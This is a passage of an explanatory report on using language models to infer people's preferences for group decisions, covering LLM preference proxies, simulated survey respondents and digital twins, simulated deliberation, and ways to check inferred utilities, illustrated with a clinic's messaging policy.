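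When few people wanted the same tasks, workers tended to prefer the tasks they got through their own applications. When competition was heavy, they preferred the tasks assigned using the model's utilities or their own rankings. A paragraph of text can therefore supply utilities good enough for a real allocation, but the comparison does not measure the accuracy of those utilities separately, because each method combined a different source of preferences with a different way of allocating tasks.

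*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies how students get places in courses. Business schools such as Wharton use a system in which students enter a value for each course and for pairs of courses that go well or badly together, and they often make mistakes. In the proposed system, the student also writes one paragraph. A language model then answers about 300 questions on which of two schedules the student would prefer, and the answers improve a mathematical model of the student's utilities.

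In the simulation, the value of the schedules that students received rose by 19.3% compared with using the entry form alone. An existing method that puts 20 questions directly to students raised it by 14.2%. No real students took part. The researchers had a language model turn simulated utilities into a paragraph, so the text contained the information the proxy needed. A real student might forget to mention that they can't tolerate 8 a.m. classes. Every course also had unlimited places, so the gain does not include any effect of competition.

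The proxy answered about 72% of the questions correctly. Without instructions to reason step by step through each schedule, its accuracy fell to about 60% and the gain was no longer statistically reliable. The researchers also simulated proxies that made random mistakes:

| Accuracy of the simulated proxy | Change in the value of the schedule |
|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% |
| 60% | +4.3% |
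| 55% | −14.2% |

A proxy that was right 55% of the time left most students worse off than having no proxy, even though in theory answers that are right more than half the time should still move the training toward the student's true utilities. Students also gained less from the real model, which was right 72% of the time, than from the simulated one, which was right 70% of the time. The estimates are too imprecise to be sure of this difference, but it could arise if a language model tends to repeat the same mistake, because random mistakes partly cancel out.

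Bidders in an auction may want some items only in combination, and six items make 64 possible bundles to value. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) compares language-model proxies with a standard method that learns a bidder's values through structured questions. It measures efficiency, the total value of what bidders receive as a share of the highest total possible. The standard method reached 75% efficiency after ten interactions with each bidder. A proxy that estimated values for the bundles not discussed reached the same level after four interactions, and one that also began with an open question about the bidder's tastes did so after two.

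GPT-4o mini simulated all 27 bidders and also played their proxies, which probably made the bidders easier for the proxies to understand. The proxies also cut every estimated value by a quarter to keep bidders from overpaying. Doing the same in the clinic would be a mistake. If the model estimated that E was worth 9 to Ana and the clinic entered 6.75, E would lose under both rules only because nobody had discussed it with her.

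Huang and colleagues also tested a combined version, in which caution worked better. After ten rounds, it switched to structured questions and gradually reduced the weight of the estimates. It made early progress nearly as fast as the pure language-model version and still ended with the bidder's exact values. The clinic could likewise treat an estimate for E as a temporary entry until Ana confirms it.

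### Where a formula did better than explanations

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people from academic communities to judge what a system for allocating donor hearts should achieve. Six numbers described each possible result: years of life gained, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a transplant, that share for each of two disadvantaged groups, and the distance hearts travel. One choice offered 0.7 more years of life per donor heart and better survival on the waiting list, but fewer transplants for people from poor communities.

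The study assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the six numbers:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

An algorithm chose comparisons that would quickly narrow down the weights, and needed about 40 per person. Participants then answered ten new, randomly chosen comparisons as a test. For the 13 people who had also explained some of their choices in writing, the weighted sum predicted 82.3% of the test answers. Language models that received the earlier answers and the explanations predicted between 65% and 73%. When the models also received the person's weights, the best one predicted 79.2%.

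With 130 test answers, the gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is four answers, so the study does not show that the formula beats a model that already has the weights. The gap to the best model without the weights is 12 answers. Either way, the explanations did not improve on the formula. Each new option differed from the earlier ones only in the same six numbers, so 40 well-chosen answers already contained most of the relevant information. Soumalias and colleagues also saw their proxies make mistakes when a comparison depended on numerical trade-offs, and the comparisons here involved only such trade-offs.

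Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the weights and trained an allocation policy on the result. In a simulation with US records from 2019, the policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the existing policy. Each person's weights added up to 1 before averaging, so a participant who cared a lot about the outcome had no more influence than one who hardly cared.

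The clinic could use a weighted sum for options that combine familiar features, such as one of X, M or Y for test results and another for appointments. The clinic would need fewer answers than there are combinations if a patient's preferences for one kind of message don't depend on the policy for another. Under E, the assistant would contact Ana's family when she could not object. This feature is new, so her earlier choices don't provide a weight for it, but what she said about her father is relevant.

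### When the model fills in the gaps

A language model will produce a number for E even if the transcript contains nothing useful. The number then comes from the model's prior, which is what it would predict for anyone. That prediction can be accurate if people largely agree, so it is hard to tell whether a good prediction came from what the person said.

Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, ran a test that separates the two sources. They asked language models to choose projects within a budget in 24 problems where about 75 real voters had approved projects such as parks or cultural events. The prompt contained either the votes as data, sentences that GPT-4o had written from the votes, or only the voters' age, sex and education. On average, the models' choices achieved 67% of the utility of a standard algorithm's choices when the prompt contained the votes as data,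 70% with the sentences and 68% with no votes.

Damle and Faltings conclude that models can infer what a community wants from text or demographic information. But the models may instead have made little use of the votes in any form. GPT-4o wrote the sentences from the votes, so they could not have contained more about the voters than the votes did. In the setup that did best with votes as data, the votes clearly helped, but turning them into sentences removed the benefit. The model reached 90% with votes as data, 79% with sentences and 82% without votes.

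In the self-driving car dilemmas studied by Blair and colleagues, a shared prior predicted people's judgments almost as well as individual models did. Small networks trained on a person's own judgments reached 79% accuracy, while networks trained on everyone's judgments together reached 77% in an earlier version of the work, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024). The prior is less helpful when it comes from the wrong population. In simulations for *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), language models wrote statements with broad support, but did significantly worse than a sampling algorithm when the researchers had not properly tuned them to the group.

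What people say about themselves also varies in how well it predicts their preferences. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed data from 1,396 people who had said how much they valued qualities such as factual accuracy or creativity in a chatbot, and had then rated its answers. These priorities matched the ratings only when the researchers measured each quality by other users' impressions of a model. They did not predict which measurable features of a text people would reward. Concrete requests were better predictors, as people who asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave less weight to length in their ratings.

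Even so, adding personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average person improved them by 1.11. Most people had only about six conversations on record, which is too few to estimate personal tastes well. Ana's interview should therefore record specific wishes. A statement like "My father must not find out, even if I'm in the hospital" would nearly settle what she thinks of E, whereas "Privacy matters to me" would leave her view uncertain.

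### Ana and the emergency policy

The clinic can first have the model estimate a typical patient's utility for E, without Ana's transcript. Suppose this estimate is 9, because most people who fell unconscious would want their family to know, and that it drops to 6 when the transcript is added. The drop shows that Ana's words affected the estimate, but not that 6 is correct.

The model's probabilities are more informative than their average. Suppose nothing she said shows whether she would accept her father finding out if it meant that her sister came. The model might give a 50% chance to a utility of 9, in case she would, and a 50% chance to 3, in case keeping him out would still matter most to her. If the clinic could not reach her, it would be right to enter the average, 6, for either rule, and E would lose. But there is a 50% chance that her real answer would make E win under both rules,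 so it is worth calling her.

When the clinic calls, Ana says she would hate the policy as Ben described it and gives it a 3. She would give a 9 to a version in which each patient names one person for the assistant to contact. Ben can say how much he values that version, but Chen still can't be reached.

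## Simulating people who were never interviewed

Given Ana's and Ben's numbers in the table, the clinic's choice between "never" and "ask first" depends on Chen. "Ask first" has the higher Nash product only if Chen values it over a seventh more than "never", and the higher utilitarian sum only if Chen values it more than 2 points above "never". The clinic has no transcript to infer Chen's values from, so a language model would have to answer in Chen's place, as a simulated stakeholder. Researchers call a group of simulated respondents a silicon sample, a term Argyle and colleagues introduced in 2023.

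The clinic may have only the contact form on which a patient listed Chen's age, sex and town. A model could expand these details into a life story. If Chen had once answered a long survey, a model could use the answers to build a digital twin, a simulation of one real person. A long interview would offer more, but a clinic that could interview Chen would ask about the policies directly, so the interview serves here as an upper limit.

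### From a contact form to a two-hour interview

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared these kinds of information on the same 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and views on society. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, and took other tests. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, which showed how often people match their own earlier answers.

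The first version of the study reported a normalized accuracy of 85% for simulations based on the interviews, meaning that they matched people's survey answers 85% as often as people matched their own when asked again. In a revised version, Claude Opus 5.5 simulated every participant from five kinds of information. People matched their own answers 79.5% of the time, and the last column shows each match rate divided by that figure.

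| Information about the person | What the clinic might have for Chen | Answers matched | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the sample's most common answer) | Nothing | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | The contact form | 60.4% | 76% |
| A paragraph the person wrote | An online profile | 59.7% | 75% |
| Survey answers | An old survey, if Chen took one | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | Nothing | 69.4% | 87% |
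| Interview and survey answers | Nothing | 72.8% | 92% |

Predictions from demographics had a normalized accuracy of 76%, but giving everyone the same answer would score 75%. Extra training didn't help much. Park and colleagues trained a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict. When given demographics, it matched only 62.2% of answers, compared with 75.2% when given interviews and surveys. So even if the clinic asked a hundred other relatives about its policies, a model would learn little from the contact form about how Chen differs from them.

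A much shorter conversation could still be useful. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A real 24-minute interview might do worse than this, because random deletion leaves a little of every topic. Still, the result is a good reason to call Chen again before simulating anything.

All the participants were Americans who answered in English. After collecting the data but before revising the study, several of the researchers co-founded companies that simulate people.

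### Invented life stories

The participants in that study wrote their own paragraphs, but many simulations use invented profiles, which can run to several paragraphs about a person's work, family and hobbies. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested how much this kind of detail improves accuracy. For each of 640 invented Korean profiles, they had GPT-6-sol choose between two positions on eight policy questions, such as whether protecting the environment should come before economic growth. They then compared the share choosing each position with real national survey results.

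With no profile, the simulated shares were off by 41 percentage points on average. Telling the model only that it was a Korean citizen reduced the gap to 39 points, and adding sex, age, education and region reduced it to 30. With the full life story, the gap was 31. A story can make a simulated Chen sound like a particular person, but nothing in it comes from Chen. If the story described a retired nurse who believes in openness, the model might well favor sharing messages for that reason alone.

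Even true details about a person may have little effect on the simulated answers once the prompt names a country. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared simulations with the European Social Survey and found that models based their answers on assumptions about the respondent's country, and that further details about the respondent did not change those assumptions.

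Real survey answers help more, particularly when they concern the subject of the new question. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain, using either seven demographic facts or about 175 of each person's answers to a survey on health, work and money. They then asked the simulated people about attitudes that affect saving for retirement. Simulations based on demographics stayed too close to the average and gave too few wrong answers and "don't knows". Those based on survey answers varied more but still gave too few extreme answers.

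The same team repeated an earlier American study of retirement saving. Simulations based on either kind of information reproduced its finding that people save more if they tolerate risk, think about the future and know about retirement planning. Only simulations based on survey answers reproduced the way these three factors combine, and even those got the size and direction of some effects wrong.

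The shortage of "don't knows" would matter for Chen, who may never have thought about AI assistants. If the simulation always produced an opinion, the clinic would get a number even when Chen's true answer was "I'd have to think about it".

### What digital twins get wrong

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of digital twins so far. The researchers built twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking and economic preferences. The real people and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 new sub-studies, on topics from privacy to hiring algorithms. This gave 164 outcomes for comparing each person with their twin.

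The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20, where 0 means that the twins' answers don't help predict who will answer higher than whom, and 1 means that they predict the differences perfectly. Twins given only demographic information reached about 0.15. Peng and colleagues also measured how close each twin's answer was to the person's, as a share of the response scale. The full twins scored 74.8%, twins with only demographics 74.6%, and the model with no personal information 73.4%. Random answers scored 62.9%, so most of the full twins' score could be reached without any information about the person.

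These results look much worse than those of Park and colleagues, partly because the tests differ. Park and colleagues predicted some answers to a survey from other answers to the same survey, while the mega-study predicted answers on new topics. The mega-study's main tests also used an older model, GPT-4.1, although GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, found a similar difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions. One system of twins came within about 2 percentage points of real polls on approval of President Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Morris, Leff and Enns work for a survey company, which has an interest in the result. Still, the clinic's question of whether an AI assistant should show a patient's messages to relatives is one of the harder ones, because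 no pollster has repeatedly asked the public about it.

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. One is insufficient individuation, as the twins' answers were closer to those of a model given no personal information than to those of the real people. Another is stereotyping, because the answers were closer still to those of twins given only demographics. A third, which the researchers call representation bias, is that the twins were more accurate for people with more education and income and for political moderates.

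The fourth distortion is ideological. The twins' answers were more accepting of algorithms in hiring than those of their human counterparts, and rated targeted online advertising as less of an intrusion on privacy. The fifth is hyper-rationality, as the twins' answers reflected facts that people don't know and contained fewer reasoning errors. The ideological bias is probably the most serious for the clinic, because the clinic's question involves both technology and privacy. A model that understates concern about both would make the same error for every absent relative, so simulating more relatives would not cancel it out.

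Better information about a person reduces some of these problems. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, simulations given both an interview and survey answers matched the real person 73% of the time and matched a simulation with no personal information 64% of the time. Simulations given only demographics matched the real person 61% of the time and the simulation with no personal information 75% of the time. Interviews and survey answers also closed about half the gap between demographic simulations and real people on seven of eight measures of distortion, but they did not reduce hyper-rationality.

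### The right average for the wrong people

A simulation can get a group's average right without distinguishing between its members. Suppose four absent relatives value "ask first" at 2, 4, 6 and 8, and each values "never" at 4.5. One simulation scores "ask first" at 5 for all four, which is the true average. Another scores it at 4, 6, 8 and 10, which puts the relatives in the right order but is 2 points too high for each.

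| | Relative 1 | Relative 2 | Relative 3 | Relative 4 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask first", real | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 | 384 |
| "Ask first", everyone average | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 625 |
| "Ask first", 2 points too high | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 28 | 1,920 |
| "Never", real | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 18 | 410 |

Both simulations are off by 2 points per person on average. The first has the right total but doesn't show that relative 1 would lose most from "ask first", while the second correlates perfectly with the real values but has the wrong total. Peng and colleagues found something similar when they asked people how much they felt a lack of control. Adding the full survey answers raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, but the average distance from people's real answers hardly changed.

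The first simulation is good enough for a clinic that uses the utilitarian sum, which depends only on the average, but not for one that uses the Nash product. For a given total, the product is highest when everyone gains equally, so a simulation that makes people too similar exaggerates the product, especially for options that divide people. In this example, "never" has the higher product among the real relatives (410 to 384), but in the simulation "ask first" appears to win by 625 to 410.

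This kind of flattening is normal. In the mega-study, twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' averages also missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, about as far off as the average of eight to ten real people would typically be. If the clinic can reach ten relatives of other patients, asking them would estimate the average roughly as well as simulating all the relatives, and would also show how much they disagree.

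### Groups as outsiders see them

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argued in 2025 that models standing in for human participants can misportray identity groups, by answering as outsiders imagine the members would, and flatten them, by giving much the same answer for every member. One likely cause is that much of the training text about a group was written by people who don't belong to it.

Flattening was severe in the Korean simulations. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-6-sol the original survey questions, which asked for a first and a second choice from a list. Two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people with the same characteristics. On housing, 98.8% of simulated people put building dedicated homes in their top two, compared with 33.7% of real respondents.

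The simulations also often got the differences between groups wrong. In 110 comparisons where real surveys showed one group favoring a position more than another, the simulations showed the same direction in 49, the opposite direction in 51, and a tie in 10. For differences of more than 5 points, they were wrong more often than right.

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pew Research Center's digital twins estimated US public opinion poorly, with particularly large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Another part of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. A model would make both errors if it gave everyone in a group that group's typical answer, because members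 would then look too similar and the groups too different.

Richer information can reduce stereotyping. Park and colleagues compared each simulation with the real person and with a stereotype, which was a simulation based only on age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations based on a paragraph written by the person agreed with the stereotype more often than they agreed with the person, by 15.6 percentage points. Simulations based on an interview and survey answers agreed with the person more often, by 3.6 points. The gap in accuracy between political groups also shrank from 7.9 to 5.2 points, which is about how much those groups differed in how consistently their members answered when asked twice.

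The clinic has none of this for Chen. If it put Chen's religion or ethnicity in the prompt, the answer might reflect what other people believe about families of that background, and the clinic could not tell from the answer alone whether it did.

### Starting from published statistics

A more cautious method starts with real figures for a population and uses a model only to adjust them. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained a model on more than 12 million published results for groups in about 40 European countries. Given the national result for a question, the model predicts how a group, such as women over 60, differs from it. When a group did differ, the model predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a conventional statistical model and between 79% and 83% for two recent Claude models.

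This is far better than the Korean result, probably partly because a model that starts from the national figure only has to predict the adjustment. The surveys also came from the same families as the training data. On new questions, the Claude models were more accurate than the trained model. Imam's company sells simulations based on the trained model but has not released it or its training data, so other researchers can't repeat the test exactly.

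The adjustments were also small, so most of the accuracy came from the published national figure. On new questions from mostly familiar surveys, about 5.6% of answers would have had to change for that figure to match a group's real answers. The model's adjustment reduced this to 4.5%, and the conventional statistical adjustment reduced it to 5.1%.

Imam adds a rule for deciding when to trust an adjustment. The system tests its adjustments on some survey questions whose answers are already known, and returns the published figure where adjusting doesn't help. In a test with an earlier model, it kept the adjustments for most opinion-survey results but almost none for a transport survey, where they would have increased the error. The clinic could similarly enter the average score from other relatives for Chen and change it only for a specific reason, such as knowing that Chen is the patient's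 main carer. The number would still be for a typical relative, and the table should label it that way.

### Simulating the discussion as well

The clinic could simulate a discussion between Ana, Ben and Chen and record their views at the end, instead of asking a simulated Chen for scores. A deliberative poll offers a way to test this method, because it surveys people before and after they learn about and discuss an issue. In 2017, a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among those who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after presentations and reading, and 59.2% after a three-day session.

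Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of real people in the first survey, giving each agent one person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. Six language models each played all the agents. Before any discussion, support for resuming construction ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model. After three rounds of debate in groups of six, a majority of the agents favored halting construction under every model.

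Most of that movement had little to do with discussion. In a control condition, each agent saw only its own earlier statements, and the final shares were within 9 points of those from the debates. In another test, agents received an argument against their current position. Between 81% and 93% switched sides when the prompt attributed the argument to their own previous turn, but far fewer switched when it came from another participant. All the models had learned that the real panel favored resuming, but disguising the plant's name did not noticeably improve any model's accuracy.

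The real session was longer than the simulated one and included experts and moderators, so a fuller simulation might do better. But a convincing transcript is not evidence of what the real group would have decided. Two other models rated earlier simulated debates on other topics as respectful and increasingly responsive, and groups in which nobody changed position scored at least as well as the others on most measures. If simulated stakeholders at the clinic all ended up supporting "ask first", they might agree because the same language model simulated them all.

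Jang and colleagues suggest using such debates to bring out arguments instead. A simulated Chen might point out that relatives who live far away often hear about an illness last. Ana and Ben could consider that point whether or not the real Chen would have made it. The researchers had no data to check whether the arguments resemble those real people make, so the clinic should treat them as suggestions.

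### How strongly, as well as which way

Most of these tests measure whether a simulation picks the right answer or gets the direction of a difference right. The clinic also needs to know how much Chen cares, and there is much less evidence on how well simulations estimate that. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (2024) was an early test of this. ChatGPT played respondents from a real election survey and rated how warmly they felt toward groups on a "feeling thermometer". Its scores varied less than real people's.

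Several newer results suggest that simulations are worse at estimating size than order. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, simulations with the richest information largely ranked the experiments correctly by effect size, but they typically made the effects about five times too large. Simulations with only demographics made them about eight times too large.

The European model shows the same weakness in the task Imam plans to use it for, forecasting how passengers will react to the closure of a metro line. When the model started from a standard formula for how travelers react to delays, it predicted that 11.8% of affected passengers would change their behavior. Without the formula, it predicted 45%, and the length of the delay made almost no difference to its predictions. A model like this might give much the same answer whether Chen finds "never" mildly inconvenient or unbearable.

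Simulated ratings can also bunch at one end of the scale. In *Conditional Endorsement*, Das, Leduc and Guha (2026) created 3,200 simulated Canadians from an international survey of adult skills and had them rate 20 government policies on AI. On a six-point scale, 99.5% of the ratings for support were in the upper half. The share was only 56.4% for ratings of whether the policy would benefit the simulated person, and 12.3% on that same question among simulated people based on respondents who had never used a digital device. Das and colleagues say their results are not estimates of public opinion, and they had no human ratings to compare them with.

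Asking what Chen would gain or lose under each policy seems more useful than asking whether Chen supports it, because the answers at least vary. But the variation may come from a stereotype. The prompts described how much each simulated person used technology, and a model could easily predict from this alone that someone without a computer would gain nothing from AI.

Asking about trade-offs gave the clinic its best measure of Ben's preferences, but it may not work with a simulated person. The closest test of this is the economic games in the study by Park and colleagues, where people's choices about sharing and trusting affected how much money they received. Interviews and survey answers did not improve the predictions, and none of the prompted simulations was clearly better than predicting the average choice for everyone. A simulated Chen could give a figure for how many hours on the phone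 "ask first" is worth, but there is little reason to believe it.

An error in the overall level of a person's scores can also change the result. Suppose a simulation correctly scores "ask first" 1 point above "never" for Chen. If Chen's scores are 6 and 5, "ask first" has the higher Nash product, by 210 to 200. If they are 9 and 8, "never" has the higher product, by 320 to 315. The choice by utilitarian sum is the same in both cases. The lack-of-control example involved this kind of error, since twins could improve at ranking people while staying just as far from their actual answers.

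### People with no data at all

The clinic's policy will also affect people who are not yet its patients, including some who have not been born. No contact form, survey or published average covers them. A language model will still answer as "a patient in 2060", but it can only draw on what people have written up to now, and nobody can compare its answer with a real one before the clinic has to decide.

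The closest evidence comes from short-term forecasts. When Imam tested the European model on surveys conducted after its underlying language model was released, it was less accurate than assuming that each group still differed from the national figure by as much as last time. Most of those questions had appeared in earlier surveys. The metro forecast is harder because the closure has not happened yet, but Imam has recorded a digital fingerprint of the prediction and its scoring rule so that nobody can change them once the real figures arrive. A forecast about patients in 2060 could not be checked this way for decades.

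For distant stakeholders, it makes more sense to work out how strong their preferences would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the clinic adds future patients to its original table as a fourth stakeholder, with the same weight as Ana, Ben and Chen. Doing so is itself a choice about who may speak for whom. Under the utilitarian sum, "ask first" would overtake "never" if future patients preferred it by more than 1 point. Under the Nash product, "ask first" would stay ahead unless they valued "never" over a sixth more than "ask first".

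A model could then list reasons why future patients might fall on either side of those lines. They may be more used to AI assistants and mind less, or messages about inherited diseases may reveal more about them than about anyone alive today. The clinic would still have to judge how likely each case is. It could also choose a policy that is easy to reverse, so that future patients can give their own answers.

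## Checking inferred utilities when no true value is on record

The clinic wants to know how far each score in its table is from the truth, but it has no true utilities to compare them with. Even Ana's score of 7 for "ask first" is only the answer she gave on one day to one kind of question.

### Answers that change

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The researchers repeated six of these choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of the patients and of the facts about them. In cases where almost everyone agreed, people nearly always gave the same answer again. In controversial cases, they departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the choice difficult. Careless clicks are unlikely to explain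 this, because participants in the larger of the paper's two studies had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

The strength of people's preferences can change too. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) reports that, for many participants, the weights that best explained their choices varied significantly between sessions. If Ana's score for "ask first" fell below 6 on another day, "never" would replace "ask first" as the winner under the Nash product. If her score rose above 8, "ask first" would replace "never" as the winner under the utilitarian sum.

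The result of a check can also depend on whether people are asked what they value or asked to choose between options. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may say relationships matter more to them than income and still choose a better-paid job over a more fulfilling one. That choice may not show what they really want, because people also act on impulse or without paying attention. Every check on a utility therefore compares one imperfect measurement with another and can catch only some kinds of error.

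### Comparing a model with the person's second answer

One check is normalized accuracy, which compares a model with the person's own consistency:

normalized accuracy = share of the person's answers that the model matches / share of their own answers that the person matches when asked again

If a model matches 68% of Ana's answers, and Ana repeats 80% of them two weeks later, the model's normalized accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. These are close to the real figures in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), the first version of the interview study by Park, Zou and colleagues. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the dataset behind the mega-study's digital twins, reports a similar ratio of 88%. Dividing by self-consistency is reasonable because no model can be expected to predict answers that Ana herself changes.

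But a high ratio may say little about what the model knows. Suppose that giving every patient the most common answer would match 64% of answers. This guess already has a normalized accuracy of 80%, so the model's 85% is only a small improvement. It is more informative to calculate how much of the gap between the simple guess and the person's self-consistency the model closes:

share of the gap closed = (model − simple guess) / (self-consistency − simple guess) = (68 − 64) / (80 − 64) = 25%

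On this measure, the best simulations in the revised study by Park and colleagues drop from 92% to 67%, and those based on demographics drop from 76% to 5%. Inconsistent people can also make a model look good. A model that matches 45% of someone's answers has a normalized accuracy of 90% if that person repeats half of them when asked again.

Correlations can mislead in a similar way. Suppose all patients rate privacy high and convenience low. A model that assigns the same two ratings to everyone will rank the questions correctly for each patient, but its ratings won't show how patients differ. As Peng and colleagues note, the interview study calculated its correlations across each person's answers to different questions. Their own correlation of 0.20 is across different people's answers to the same question, which is a harder test and closer to what the clinic needs to know about Chen.

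Asking twice also can't reveal a mistake that the person makes both times. If Ana thinks "ask first" means that the assistant asks her father, her two answers may agree but be about a policy the clinic isn't considering.

### Predicting choices the model hasn't seen

The clinic could instead ask Ana ten questions, show the model her answers to eight and have it predict the other two. Fish and colleagues did this by hiding one of each participant's ratings from GPT-4o. The test shows whether the model can predict answers it hasn't seen, at least to similar questions.

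The hidden questions need to be hard enough to test strength of preference. Almost any set of scores for Ana would predict that she prefers "never" to "always". But if the model gives "ask first" a score of 7, it should predict that she would choose "ask first" over a lottery with a 60% chance of "never" and a 40% chance of "always". It should also predict that she would choose the lottery if the chance of "never" rose to 80%. If she chose the lottery at 60%, the score of 7 would be too high.

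Hidden choices can also test a formula. Some methods for dividing a public budget ask people only for their ideal budget, then use a formula to work out how much they would like any other. Suppose someone's ideal is to give three departments 50, 30 and 20% of the money. Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, show that three common formulas disagree about which of these alternatives the person would like best:

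| Alternative budget | Sum of the differences from the ideal | Straight-line distance from the ideal | Lowest funding as a share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41, 30, 29 | 18 | 12.7 | 82% |
| 43, 40, 17 | 20 | 12.6 | 85% |
| 43, 26, 31 | 22 | 13.6 | 86% |

A person who uses the sum of the differences would choose 41, 30, 29, because it has the lowest total difference. One who uses straight-line distance would choose 43, 40, 17. One who uses the last formula, which is based on the department that does worst compared with its ideal amount, would choose 43, 26, 31.

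Amster and colleagues tested five formulas on members of an online panel in Israel. In each poll, people gave their ideal budget and then chose one budget from each of ten pairs of other budgets. Two of the formulas made opposite predictions for every pair. In 58% of cases, neither formula predicted all ten of a person's choices. Allowing one mistake in ten only reduced this to about 48%.

This was a hard test, because the researchers picked pairs on which the formulas disagreed strongly. Someone choosing at random would match one of the two formulas on all ten pairs only about once in 500 polls, so the formulas do describe some people. But most participants either treated an increase differently from a cut of the same size or cared more about some departments than others. A much better assumption was the weaker one that people prefer a budget that is closer to their ideal for at least one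 department and no further away for the rest. When offered such a budget, 91% of participants chose it at least nine times out of ten.

The clinic can therefore be fairly confident that Ana will prefer a policy closer to her ideal in every respect, but it shouldn't use a standard formula to calculate how much more she will prefer it. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* warns that systems that choose their own questions often assume such formulas because they make the next question easier to find. Such a system could choose its questions efficiently and still fit Ana's answers to the wrong formula.

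Getting a group's average right is weaker evidence, as the example of the four relatives showed. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found the same problem when they reconstructed 12 behavioral studies with digital twins. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) argues that partial checks of this kind cannot rule out systematic bias, even under favorable conditions. A model might predict relatives' views on appointments and bills very well and still be wrong about every relative's view on mental health notes.

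### Testing a model before the human results are public

A model can also do well on a test because the results were in its training data. Peng and colleagues raise this concern about earlier tests of digital twins, which relied on well-known surveys and experiments. Abdel Haq and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting GPT-5.4's answers before publishing the human findings.

The researchers showed about 2,900 American adults pairs of fictional life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Each story described a person's work, relationships, hobbies and death in a few paragraphs. The researchers randomly varied details such as income, age at death and whether the person had a hard time at work. GPT-5.4 was told to answer as an adult American and chose between the lives in the same pairs, once directly and once after reasoning about the choice.

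| Comparison | Correlation | Same choice (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.22 | 61% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, answering directly | 0.33 | 66% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person four weeks later | 0.49 | 74% |

GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. With reasoning, its normalized accuracy was just over 90%, even though it had no information about the individual. A coin toss would score about 67%.

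GPT-5.4 has an advantage here because its answers are less erratic than people's. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that people follow a stable preference most of the time and otherwise choose at random. If n is the share of random choices, the correlation between a person's first and second answers is (1 − n)². A correlation of 0.49 means that people behave as if they chose at random 30% of the time. After removing this noise, the researchers estimate that an average of 80% of people prefer the same life in a pair. They also estimate that GPT-5.4 correctly inferred the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answered directly and 92% when it reasoned first, with standard errors of about 12 percentage points.

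The study also measured how strongly people held their preferences by calculating how much income they would trade for other things. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, it valued a long life 44% more than people did and gave hardship at work 32% less weight. When it reasoned first, it gave both too much weight, by 126% and 75%. Only the 126% difference is clearly distinguishable from sampling error. Still, reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at predicting which life people would choose and apparently worse at estimating how much they cared about its features. This is a reason for caution in the clinic, because a model that passes a test on choices may still supply the wrong numbers for a utilitarian sum.

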